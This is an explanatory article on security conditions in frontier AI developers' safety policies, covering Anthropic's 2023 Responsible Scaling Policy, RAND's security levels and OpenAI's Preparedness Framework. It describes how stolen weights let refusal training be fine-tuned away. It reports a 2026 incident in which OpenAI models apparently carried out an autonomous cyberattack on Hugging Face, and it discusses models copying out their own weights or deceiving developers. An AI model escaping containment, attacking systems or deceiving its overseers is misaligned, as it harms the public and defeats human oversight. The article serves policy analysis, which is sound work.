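# Weight-security requirements as a condition for continuing to train frontier AI models

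## Why stolen weights make an unreleased model dangerous

A security condition is a clause in an AI developer's safety policy that allows the company to train or further develop a more capable model only if it can protect that model from theft to a stated standard. Anthropic (2023), the company behind the Claude models, wrote the first one into its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Google later adopted clauses of their own. Many familiar safety measures, such as refusals of dangerous requests and limits on who may open an account, apply to models already in use. A security condition applies before the model has customers, and it can halt development. The case for checking this early is that a model is a set of files, so anyone who copies the files has the model, even if it was never released.

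### What a thief gets

A language model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in that function that training adjusts. They start out more or less random. Software feeds the model text, measures the error in its predictions, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this for weeks or months. RAND, a US research organisation, estimates in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, take up terabytes of storage.

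The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout the run so that a hardware failure does not wipe out weeks of work and so that staff can test the model as it improves. Each checkpoint is a working model with the abilities it had reached by that point in training, so the developer's disks can hold a model with a dangerous ability before anyone has set a release date. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's counterpart to the RSP, provides for risk assessment on "various checkpoints or versions of a model", before as well as after deployment.

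RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, public access through an interface, and installation on another organisation's machines. The first three do not require a release. Lisa Thiergart said in the talk *Security* that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres.

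Theft is attractive because it avoids most of the cost of developing a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a rival reproducing such a model would also need the data and the methods. To run a stolen copy, a thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND put the cost of computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is simple enough for an engineer to memorize, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently, and cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

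### Which safeguards travel with the copy

A company that offers a useful but potentially dangerous model through its own servers can train it to refuse certain requests and use separate programs, called classifiers, to scan what users type and what the model answers. Its staff can look for patterns of abuse and close accounts. If someone gets around these safeguards, the company can fix the weakness or take the model offline.

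If someone copies the weights and runs them elsewhere, the classifiers stay behind because they are separate software on the developer's machines, and so do the accounts and logs. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the same problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download. It notes that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model. A developer whose weights are stolen also lacks that control over the copy, but did not choose to give it up.

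A stolen copy keeps its refusal training, because that training changed the weights themselves, but refusal training is also the easiest safeguard to undo. Whoever holds the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on a small set of examples in which it complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments that show this. Lermen and colleagues reversed the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples, and Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data weakened a model's refusals.

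Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a frontier model of 2026 would cost more to retrain. Newer evidence supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused, and the testers asked again. This is weak evidence about how well a heavily guarded model's safeguards would hold up, because the developer of an open-weight model may not have trained it hard to refuse.

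Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic judges a model by what someone could get out of it with extra work costing up to 1% of the original training cost. Anthropic states that refusal training can "almost certainly" be fine-tuned away within that budget. For GPT-4, 1% of the reported training cost would be $780,000, several thousand times what Lermen and colleagues spent. The policy also covers a model that is dangerous at any stage of training, for example after the long first phase on general text, when it has had no safety training and a thief would have no refusals to remove.

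The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the release of open weights as irreversible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point about the risks that spread with them. Unlike an open release, a theft may happen without the developer noticing. According to RAND, most skilled groups that establish themselves inside a network stay there for years before anyone finds them.

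### Possession and use

Anthropic's 2023 policy separates "deployment risks", which come from people actively using a model, from risks that "arise from merely possessing" one. Under the policy, the company must have measures against deployment risks in place before it deploys a model, and measures against the risks of possession before it trains one or continues training it.

Suppose that at some checkpoint a model becomes able to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. The company can prevent misuse by customers by keeping the model from them, but someone could still steal the weights. The expected harm from holding the weights is roughly the chance of theft multiplied by the harm a thief could then do with them. Release can raise the chance of theft because it puts copies on more servers, but withholding release doesn't bring that chance to zero or reduce the harm a thief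 could do. To reduce the remaining risk, the company would have to improve security, delete the weights, or decide not to create them.

Security has to be a condition on training because some of the protections that RAND describes may take years to build, whereas a training run can cross a danger threshold in weeks. A company that starts on security only after its finished model turns out to be dangerous will hold exposed weights until the protections are ready, unless it deletes the weights and loses the model. To avoid both outcomes, it has to have the security in place before training crosses the threshold.

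Google draws the same distinction in its 2026 framework. For models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, it requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, "not internal deployment or further development". Protecting the weights counts towards both. Internal use complicates this distinction. Employees usually run unreleased models, and these models increasingly run as agents on the company's own systems, so Anthropic's 2023 rules on use covered internal users too.

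### How much a thief could do

A thief who steals terabytes of weights needs many specialised chips working together just to load them, and people who can set up the software and do the fine-tuning. For small jobs this is a modest hurdle. AISI ran models through a simulated attack on a corporate network and paid roughly $85 for a run of 100 million tokens on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At list prices, the same amount of text from DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have cost an estimated $1.19. Those are prices for rented access, and a thief would have to find the machines, but they suggest that one attack does not take a data centre. Using a stolen model to speed up a rival's AI research would take more computing power, because the benefit grows with the number of copies the thief can run. Google, in describing that danger, specifies an actor "with adequate computational resources", which is likely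 to mean a state or a large company.

Stolen weights can reach even the least capable users, because a criminal group can sell them and an angry employee can post them online. Google points out that the people who would gain most from a model's help with a biological or chemical weapon have few resources, so they are unlikely to break into a well-run company, and that skilled thieves often have experts already. This is a good reason to worry less about theft, but only if the thief keeps the weights. Google acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging and recommends more than basic security for models that could help with such weapons.

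Securing a model's weights also stops being useful once equally capable weights are free to download. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. In mid-2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier used outside data to estimate the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. If the gap stays this short, securing a model's weights delays others' access to equal capabilities by months.

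Defenders can use the months of delay to fix their systems, and that delay is worth more than those figures suggest for two reasons. AISI counted from release dates, but a model exists inside the company before then, so a theft during development would give others the ability earlier than the measured gap implies. AISI also warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April 2026.

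Developers disagree over how much other companies' models should affect the security they require for their own. Google may accept lower security for a model that can do little more than public models with weaker protection. Anthropic ruled out that comparison in 2023, arguing that it invites a "race to the bottom" and that another company's dangerous model does not make one's own acceptable. This is part of a broader disagreement over whether a company should bind itself when its rivals do not. Anthropic had promised to do so, but gave up that promise in February 2026.

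Weight security also leaves outsiders other ways to obtain a model's abilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based firms of extracting abilities from American models by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Distillation needs a steady supply of answers, so an outsider can hardly use it on a model that only the company can query. Know-how is harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that, unlike weights, the methods behind a model are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of them.

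### Theft and escape

Anthropic's 2023 policy used "containment" for two dangers. A person could steal the weights, either by breaking in from outside or by abusing a position inside the company, or the model could escape through its own actions. Later usage mostly keeps "containment" for escape and uses "weight security" for protection against people who would copy or alter the weights.

An escaping model might copy its own weights to an outside computer, with the same result as a theft. It might also do damage beyond its test environment, such as through a cyberattack, without its weights leaving the developer's servers. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, describe the incident that made escape a practical concern. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack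 on its infrastructure. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack.

Some defences work against both theft by people and escape by the model itself, such as a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the storage system. Others address only one. Background checks do not stop a model that finds a hole in its test environment, and disconnecting a training run from the internet does not stop a bribed engineer with physical access to the machines. Google uses RAND's scale for models that might copy themselves out, though it acknowledges that RAND did not design the scale for this. In 2023 Anthropic judged that models at the level it was then preparing for were unlikely to steal their own weights or survive long outside, so the measures it required before training them were mainly against theft by people. By August 2026 the emphasis had shifted towards containing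 models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident among its reasons for stronger monitoring and containment across all stages of training. A company can defend well against one danger but not the other, so a pause to prevent escapes is poor evidence about its defences against spies.

### The RAND security levels

Calling a system secure means little without specifying the attacker. RAND proposed five security levels in its 2024 report, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the strongest kind of operation a system should withstand.

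| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples | Strength of the assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random | Likely to stop them |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a low-priority attempt | Likely to stop most attempts |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Likely to stop them |
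| SL4 | Leading state institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in the kind of operation the top states can run more than 100 times a year | Likely to stop most operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations such a state puts first | One could plausibly claim that it stops most of them |

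To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. The researchers then assigned each protective measure to the lowest security level at which the matching attack scored above 1. Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for every class of attacker up to criminal syndicates but feasible for states, which is one reason SL4 requires so much more than SL3.

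The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 must also meet the requirements of SL1 and SL2. SL3 is the first level to cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest remaining risks for a company at SL2. The attacker may be the same country at SL4 and SL5, but at SL5 it wants the weights more. Both levels require isolated storage and major sacrifices of convenience, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

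Each level has a goal (the attacker to withstand) and a benchmark (a list of concrete measures). RAND presents the benchmarks as a starting point for security teams rather than a compliance standard. Google states that its levels follow RAND's goals but not its benchmarks. Two companies that cite SL3 may therefore have promised quite different measures.

### The form of a security condition

A simple security condition might require a company to have security that withstands criminal groups and insiders if tests show that its model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. If the company didn't meet that requirement, it would have to stop training until it did. The chief executive would decide whether the test results triggered the requirement and whether the security met it.

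The trigger for stronger safeguards is usually a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that most company policies define such thresholds and check them against test results. The trigger's reliability depends on how good the tests are and when companies run them. If a company tests only before release rather than during training, the weights will already have existed for a while by the time a test comes back positive.

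In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the threshold determines when the company upgrades its protections, and the "Required Safeguards" set the standard they must meet. A standard can specify an attacker to defend against or list measures to take. Some policies also accept interim measures, which are temporary protections meant to give the same assurance until the full standard is in place. If a policy allows these too freely, the requirement can become meaningless.

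Whether a clause is a security condition at all depends on what happens when a company's security is inadequate. If the only consequence is a delayed release, the clause does not reduce the risk of holding weights that could be stolen. A stricter clause stops the training run or forbids the company from starting the next one. The strictest clause orders the company to delete weights that already exist.

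Most policies split the decision about whether training can continue. Someone has to judge whether the model has reached the threshold, someone has to certify the security, and someone can rewrite the clause. In a voluntary policy, all of them may work for the company that wants to keep training.

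## Anthropic's first policy, September 2023: no training beyond what security can protect

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023, when Claude 2 was the company's best model. Anthropic wrote it with advice from ARC Evals, now called METR, which was developing a general template for such policies with AI researcher Paul Christiano. The main promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. "Scaling" covered better training methods as well as more computing power. Anthropic reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, but otherwise the promise did not depend on what its rivals did.

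### Security to train, more safeguards to use

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

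Each level had containment measures, which Anthropic needed in place to train a model, and deployment measures, which it needed in place to use one. At ASL-3, the deployment measures included automatic detection of misuse and a long trial in which world-class experts tried and failed to get dangerous help from the model. If the experts kept succeeding, Anthropic could continue training the model with the required security but had to keep it away from users. Anthropic had to stop training if the security wasn't ready, even if the experts had failed.

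In the policy's detailed rules, Anthropic committed to "pause training before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures" it had in place, and tied delays in release to the deployment measures. Some readers suspected from the "and/or" in the main promise that Anthropic could meet it by postponing a release while training continued, but the detailed rules don't support that reading.

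Besides security against theft, containment at ASL-3 required Anthropic to restrict knowledge of its training techniques to staff who needed it. Anthropic also had to define ASL-4 and write tests for it before training an ASL-3 model, so a training run could be held up even if security was adequate.

When Anthropic published the policy, it had worked out only the autonomy half of the trigger for ASL-3. A model met the autonomy threshold if it passed at least half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. It passed a task if it succeeded in any of ten attempts, each with a budget of about $1,000. One of the five placeholder tasks was to build a working copy of Anthropic's own service at a mistyped web address and collect the access keys of customers who landed there. Anthropic had not yet set a threshold for misuse, which it saw as the main danger of a stolen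 ASL-3 model. It was still working out with outside experts which abilities related to biological weapons would count and how to test for them.

### Which thieves ASL-3 security had to stop

At ASL-2, Anthropic only had to defend against opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3, even persistent non-state attackers had to be unlikely to succeed. Anthropic listed hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies, roughly the same attackers RAND later put at SL3. It excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state.

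The policy said that states should not be able to steal the weights "without significant expense". Anthropic gave no figure, and an expense that is significant for a small country may be routine for a large intelligence agency, so the phrase gives little assurance. Anthropic left serious protection against states to higher safety levels because it expected models to increase the danger from non-state attackers first.

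An appendix previewed the measures, which Anthropic had developed in consultation with the authors of RAND's then unpublished report. Several limited what a single employee, or someone who had taken over an employee's account, could do:

- Anthropic would keep the weights in central, restricted storage, and staff would work with them through a managed interface instead of downloading them.
- Sensitive actions would need more than one person.
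- Work computers would run only approved software.
- Each set of credentials would allow a limited number of queries to a model.

Other measures were meant to catch intruders or make tampering visible. Anthropic would keep an inventory of all the software it used and cryptographically sign its own software, so that nobody could swap in an altered version unnoticed. It would search its premises for intrusions and set up honeypots, decoys that raise an alarm when someone accesses them. A dedicated team with access to the company's designs and code would simulate attacks, including attacks by dishonest employees.

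Anthropic called these "security themes" and promised a fuller list once RAND had published. An auditor can easily check some of them, such as whether researchers can download the weights, but others, such as "funding for substantial capacity", are harder to verify. The 2023 policy did not require an outside body to certify ASL-3 security before training went ahead. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, was responsible for seeing that Anthropic kept its commitments and reported any deficiencies each quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

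### What happened when a test came back positive

If a model in training triggered the test for ASL-3 and the ASL-3 containment measures already existed, staff had to make sure they were active for that model, and training could continue. If the measures didn't exist yet, case 2 of Anthropic's rules applied. It required Anthropic to pause training and analyse how dangerous the model was, and the next step depended on the result.

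Case 2a covered false alarms. The analysis had to show that the test was too cautious and that the model was not close to ASL-3. Anthropic then had to write a better test and amend the policy before it resumed training, and amendments needed the board's approval after consultation with the Trust. The policy needed some provision like this because the tests of 2023 were crude and some were bound to trigger too early. But a company that is eager to resume training can usually find reasons to dismiss an alarming test result. Having to amend a public document made this harder to do quietly, though nobody outside Anthropic's own governing bodies had to agree.

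In case 2b, the model really was close to the next level, and training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and implemented its containment measures. This security condition had no deadline and made no allowance for interim measures.

Case 2c covered a model that had passed the danger level before anyone noticed. Anthropic had to lock down access to the weights immediately. The chief executive, the chief information security officer and others would then meet to decide whether the model was dangerous enough to delete. Locking down access would leave an intruder fewer accounts to hijack, but the weights would still be protected by security that Anthropic itself considered too weak. Deletion would remove the risk, but Anthropic set no standard for how much danger would justify it, and the group would be deciding whether to destroy the product of a very expensive training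 run. Anthropic also had to investigate what went wrong and change the policy, for example by testing more often.

(A further case, 2d, dealt with models already on sale whose abilities Anthropic had underestimated. It would stop offering such a model to new customers and check the existing uses for serious risks.)

### The arithmetic of the buffer

Cases 2a and 2b help only if the test triggers before the model is dangerous. Anthropic couldn't test continuously, since a serious test takes time and may require fine-tuning the model first. Instead, it tested at intervals and aimed to set the tests to trigger early.

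Anthropic committed to test its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute, in the middle of a training run if necessary. It also committed to test every three months, in case better fine-tuning or tools had made an existing model more capable. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that an equally good model would have needed without any improvement in methods. If a better method makes training twice as efficient, a run on the same chips counts double. Anthropic estimated effective compute from measures such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

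If a model becomes dangerous at an effective compute of D, the sixfold buffer Anthropic aimed for means that a model should first trigger the test at D/6. In the worst case, staff test a model just below that point, so it doesn't trigger the test and training continues. The next test comes after a fourfold rise in effective compute, at 4 × D/6, or about two thirds of D. The model triggers this test, and its effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before it reaches D. Anthropic wanted that room so that training could safely continue while its staff ran the tests.

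The same sum for smaller buffers shows how much depends on the number six:

| True size of the buffer | Highest level at which a model escapes the test | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| 6× | just under 0.17 D | 0.67 D |
| 5× | just under 0.20 D | 0.80 D |
| 4× | just under 0.25 D | 1.00 D |
| 3× | just under 0.33 D | 1.33 D |

With a fourfold buffer, Anthropic will at worst discover the problem just as the model becomes dangerous. With a threefold buffer, it may discover the problem a third too late, which is case 2c. The scheme can therefore tolerate an error of up to a factor of 1.5 in the size of the buffer, or less if training continues during the tests.

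That is a small margin, because nobody knew how to measure the buffer. Setting it requires knowing how much more computing power separates a model that passes half the autonomy tasks from one that is dangerous. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published eight months into the policy, Anthropic wrote that it hoped to make such precise predictions "in future". It had found that each new generation of models had abilities that were unusually hard to anticipate.

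It is also hard to find out everything a model can do. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023) that companies could test reliably for dangerous abilities if they used fine-tuning and careful engineering. David Krueger, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models, such as having them reason step by step. Hubinger conceded that his claim had probably been too strong, but thought that such techniques usually added little compared with scaling. That estimate now looks too low, since companies train models to reason at length. Hubinger also suggested that the problem was much smaller if a company kept its largest model mostly in-house. But someone who steals the weights can keep them and apply techniques that didn't exist when the developer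 ran its tests.

### What Anthropic admitted in October 2024

When Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024, it reviewed the policy's first year and listed where it had fallen short. In one unnamed domain, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It said it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because model abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

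Anthropic made the admission about only one domain, but its reason applies to all of them. If no available technique could give a confident estimate, then the buffer of six was a target in every domain, even where staff had designed the tests with it in mind. The 2023 text is consistent with this, since Anthropic wrote only that it had "aimed" for a buffer of that size.

Some of the tests had also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Without them, a model can look weaker than it is and reach the test's threshold later than it should. If, for illustration, the missing techniques were worth a doubling of effective compute, a sixfold buffer would shrink to threefold, and the worst case would be a model a third past the danger level. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its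 models by much.

The remaining lapses were minor. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, and had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without amending the policy, although one reading of the text required an amendment. Together, the lapses mean that the 2023 policy's guarantee that Anthropic would stop short of D was in practice an informed guess, but they don't show that a dangerous model was poorly secured in that first year.

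### Paying for a pause

A developer that stops training still has to pay for staff and computing power while competitors catch up. Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training", or a long gap between training a model and releasing it. During a pause, it would work on the missing security, and its partners would keep access to the models they already had. It also committed to document and test the procedure for stopping a training run.

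This promise is important because a company that depends financially on its next model will find it hard to choose case 2b over case 2a. But Anthropic did not specify an amount of money or a length of pause. Planning for a pause of either two weeks or two years would have satisfied the promise, so an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic was keeping it.

### Was it a promise to pause?

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, calls the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy that the company was adopting unilaterally. Anthropic also sent the document as one of nine responses in a letter of October 5, 2023, according to its *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023).

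The sharpest argument about the policy took place later that month, in the comments on a post by Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) discussed whether to support a pause in AI development, and disclosed a marriage to Anthropic's president and a financial interest in the company. One commenter complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, for how long, or what would let it resume. Hubinger replied, somewhat heatedly, that the conditions were in the policy's text.

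Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, then made a better version of the complaint. He argued that the security conditions were a checklist of things Anthropic already planned to do and could finish whenever it liked, at some cost. He considered it a pause only if a company wanted to continue but couldn't, and he saw no realistic way for this checklist to cause one.

Hubinger agreed that Anthropic could always complete the list with enough time and effort, and that this made the commitment to pause fairly weak. Hubinger thought the commitment still mattered because it required security to be in place before the capability. If the capability came first, training had to wait. Hubinger also thought a weak commitment was proportionate, because a model that had only just reached ASL-3 would not be very dangerous as long as Anthropic didn't deploy it.

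The two agreed about most of the facts but disagreed about whether a company that can finish a checklist will finish it in time. The evidence from Anthropic's programme favours Hubinger. By May 2024, about 8% of Anthropic's employees were working on security or something close to it, and the company expected that share to grow. It considered a compromised employee device its biggest risk, and was replacing standing access to the weights with temporary permissions that needed a colleague's approval. Meeting the ASL-3 standard would mean changing "every aspect of employees' day-to-day workflows". A company can't do all that in the weeks between a positive test and the next checkpoint, so if it starts late, it will have to stop training.

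If the company starts early, the checklist never stops its training, and the policy's defenders regarded this as a success. Anthropic told the British government that the prospect of a pause gave it a direct incentive to solve the safety problems blocking further scaling. Paul Christiano, by then a trustee of the Trust, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that Anthropic's policy reduced risk by creating urgency around the key protections and by making a pause more likely if the company couldn't put them in place quickly enough. But an outsider who sees no pause can't easily tell whether the policy worked or never had any force. Habryka's objection is weaker at higher levels, where, according to Anthropic's early sketch, sufficient security would probably need new research and years of planning.

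Other critics were less concerned with the checklist than with who would apply it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had called for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4, replied to Hubinger's post. Aguirre argued that a company that pauses until it believes things are safe faces the same competitive pressure that drives scaling, which pushes it to avoid pausing and to end any pause quickly. Aguirre wanted developers to show an outside body that scaling was safe before they went ahead, whereas Anthropic's policy let training go ahead unless the company's own tests gave a warning. Another commenter quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in an interview that the plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary".

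Hubinger answered that anyone who wants a pause must have in mind some condition for ending it, and should try to get that condition written into policies like Anthropic's. Companies would accept this more readily than an immediate stop, because they would be giving up future gains rather than present ones. Hubinger expected governments to turn the voluntary policies into law later, which would have answered much of Aguirre's objection. In early 2025, a commenter looking back at *RSPs are pauses done right* thought the title roughly right for policies that governments enforce but wrong for voluntary ones, which were unlikely to make a company pause alone until it was reasonably safe to continue.

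Hubinger was right about what the text committed Anthropic to. A year later, Anthropic described the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund also read the older policy as a commitment to pause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 analysis for the research centre GovAI. Habryka created a market on the play-money site Manifold for betting on whether Anthropic would actually stop scaling for a month or longer because of its October 2023 security commitments. Habryka and Hubinger would decide the outcome together, with named referees in case they disagreed.

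One participant worried that Anthropic might pause for a month or two, make a token effort and carry on. They put the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at about 5%. Another asked what would happen if Anthropic dropped the commitments and wrote new ones. Habryka answered that the market would resolve to "no" unless the new commitments were roughly as strong or stronger in every respect, because otherwise the old ones would turn out not to have mattered. Traders put the chance of a pause at 11%.

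## OpenAI and other developers write their own clauses, December 2023 to 2025

OpenAI published its first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), on December 18, three months after Anthropic's. Both companies distinguished the risks of possessing a model from the risks of using it, and both were prepared to stop development before release. Anthropic had made security a condition of training, but OpenAI's framework had one rule about security and another about stopping development, and the two rules used different ratings of the same model.

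### A rating with the safeguards off

OpenAI tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without people. It rated each model low, medium, high or critical for each danger.

Staff would run the same tests on two versions of a model. The first had no safeguards, and OpenAI would also fine-tune copies of it for particular kinds of misuse to find the worst it could do. This gave the "pre-mitigation" rating. The second version had its safeguards in place, such as refusal training, and gave the "post-mitigation" rating. OpenAI then applied three rules, which it called safety baselines:

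- **Asset protection.** If a model reached at least High before mitigation, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company would harden its security against theft by the time the model got there.
- **Restricting deployment.** OpenAI would deploy only models that were Medium or below after mitigation.
- **Restricting development.** OpenAI would develop a model further only if it was High or below after mitigation. Work to make the model safer could continue regardless.

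Together, the rules have these results:

| Before mitigation | After mitigation | Hardened security | Further development | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Medium | Not required | Allowed | Allowed |
| High | Medium | Required | Allowed | Allowed |
| High | High | Required | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Critical | High | Required | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Critical | Critical | Required | Safety work only | Not allowed |

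Suppose a model can teach someone with one undergraduate biology course to make a known pathogen, and refusal training stops it from doing so. The model is rated High before mitigation and Medium after, so OpenAI may release it. The Medium rating is fair for customers, who can only use the model with its safeguards on. But a thief can fine-tune the refusals away and restore the High capability. If OpenAI had based its security on the Medium rating, better refusals would have justified weaker protection of the weights.

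In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the beta, Zvi Mowshowitz said he wanted the first rating partly because a model might be stolen and partly because it might deceive its developers about whether the safeguards had worked.

OpenAI's rule about stopping training used a model's rating after mitigation. OpenAI could therefore go on training a model that was Critical before mitigation and High after, and a thief who removed the refusals would have a Critical model. Only the asset-protection rule guarded against this. That rule set a deadline for the security, but OpenAI did not say that training would stop if it missed the deadline.

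A model's second rating came from running capability tests on the safeguarded model, which don't measure how easily someone could steal it. OpenAI later called this way of judging safeguards "flawed". On a more generous reading of the stopping rule, poor security could still in principle have kept the second rating at Critical, because OpenAI counted "containment measures" among its mitigations.

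One of OpenAI's examples supports the stricter reading. In it, staff discover a better prompting technique and forecast that a model will become Critical at hacking by the time its training ends in six months. OpenAI stops training until mitigations can hold the model at High. It also adds security against "all newly relevant actors", but resuming training depends only on the mitigations.

Mowshowitz objected to counting mitigations at this stage. He argued that if a model reaches Critical at any point during training, the danger already exists, and the developer doesn't know that the training process itself is safe. He wanted OpenAI to stop when further development might make a model Critical before mitigation, which is close to the rule Anthropic had adopted for its own safety levels.

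### What the beta required of security

OpenAI defined hardened security as network and computing controls "designed to help prevent" theft, and made its Security team responsible for both implementing and assessing them. It did not specify a general class of attacker to defend against. In another example, where a model is rated High at persuasion, the relevant thieves would probably include foreign disinformation groups, so OpenAI evidently meant to decide which attackers to defend against based on the danger the model posed.

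Hardening "might require" OpenAI to limit access to a list of named people, with strict approval for each use, to run the model only in restricted environments, and to give information security a higher priority. Mowshowitz objected to the word "might" and thought OpenAI should have restricted access years earlier. As the leading company at the time, it had the most to lose from a theft.

A model was Critical for autonomy if it could copy itself out "under current prevailing security". Weak security would therefore make a model Critical sooner, and OpenAI could raise the threshold by improving its defences. OpenAI sketched tests for this, including whether a model could break through any important layer of defence around its weights or persuade an employee to copy them.

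OpenAI recognised that hardening security takes time, and promised forecasts and monthly reports so that it could start early. It would test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase, and Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for the shorter interval. However, OpenAI set no safety buffer like Anthropic's sixfold one. If a model reached High risk just after a test, staff might not find out until its effective compute had nearly doubled, unless they had forecast it.

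### The 2025 version: High and Critical

On April 15, 2025, OpenAI replaced the beta with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dropped the low and medium levels and the rating of models after mitigation. High now meant that a model could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical meant that it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

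Three tracked categories remained. All three require the same High security controls, but the other safeguards differ:

| Category | A High model can | Required besides High security | A Critical model can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Help a novice with basic training create a known threat | Safeguards against misuse before external deployment | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a threat without human help |
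| Cybersecurity | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities automatically | Safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Nothing further | Automate AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

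OpenAI requires "appropriate security controls" for High models "as they are developed", but does not require misuse safeguards until release. For self-improvement, security is the only requirement at High. OpenAI says that by then it needs to have made significant progress on the large security investments that the Critical level will require.

OpenAI did not say what happens if a High model's security falls short during development. It ruled out deploying such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but no clause requires the company to stop training. High security is therefore an obligation during development, but not fully a condition for continuing to train.

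### What a Critical model triggers

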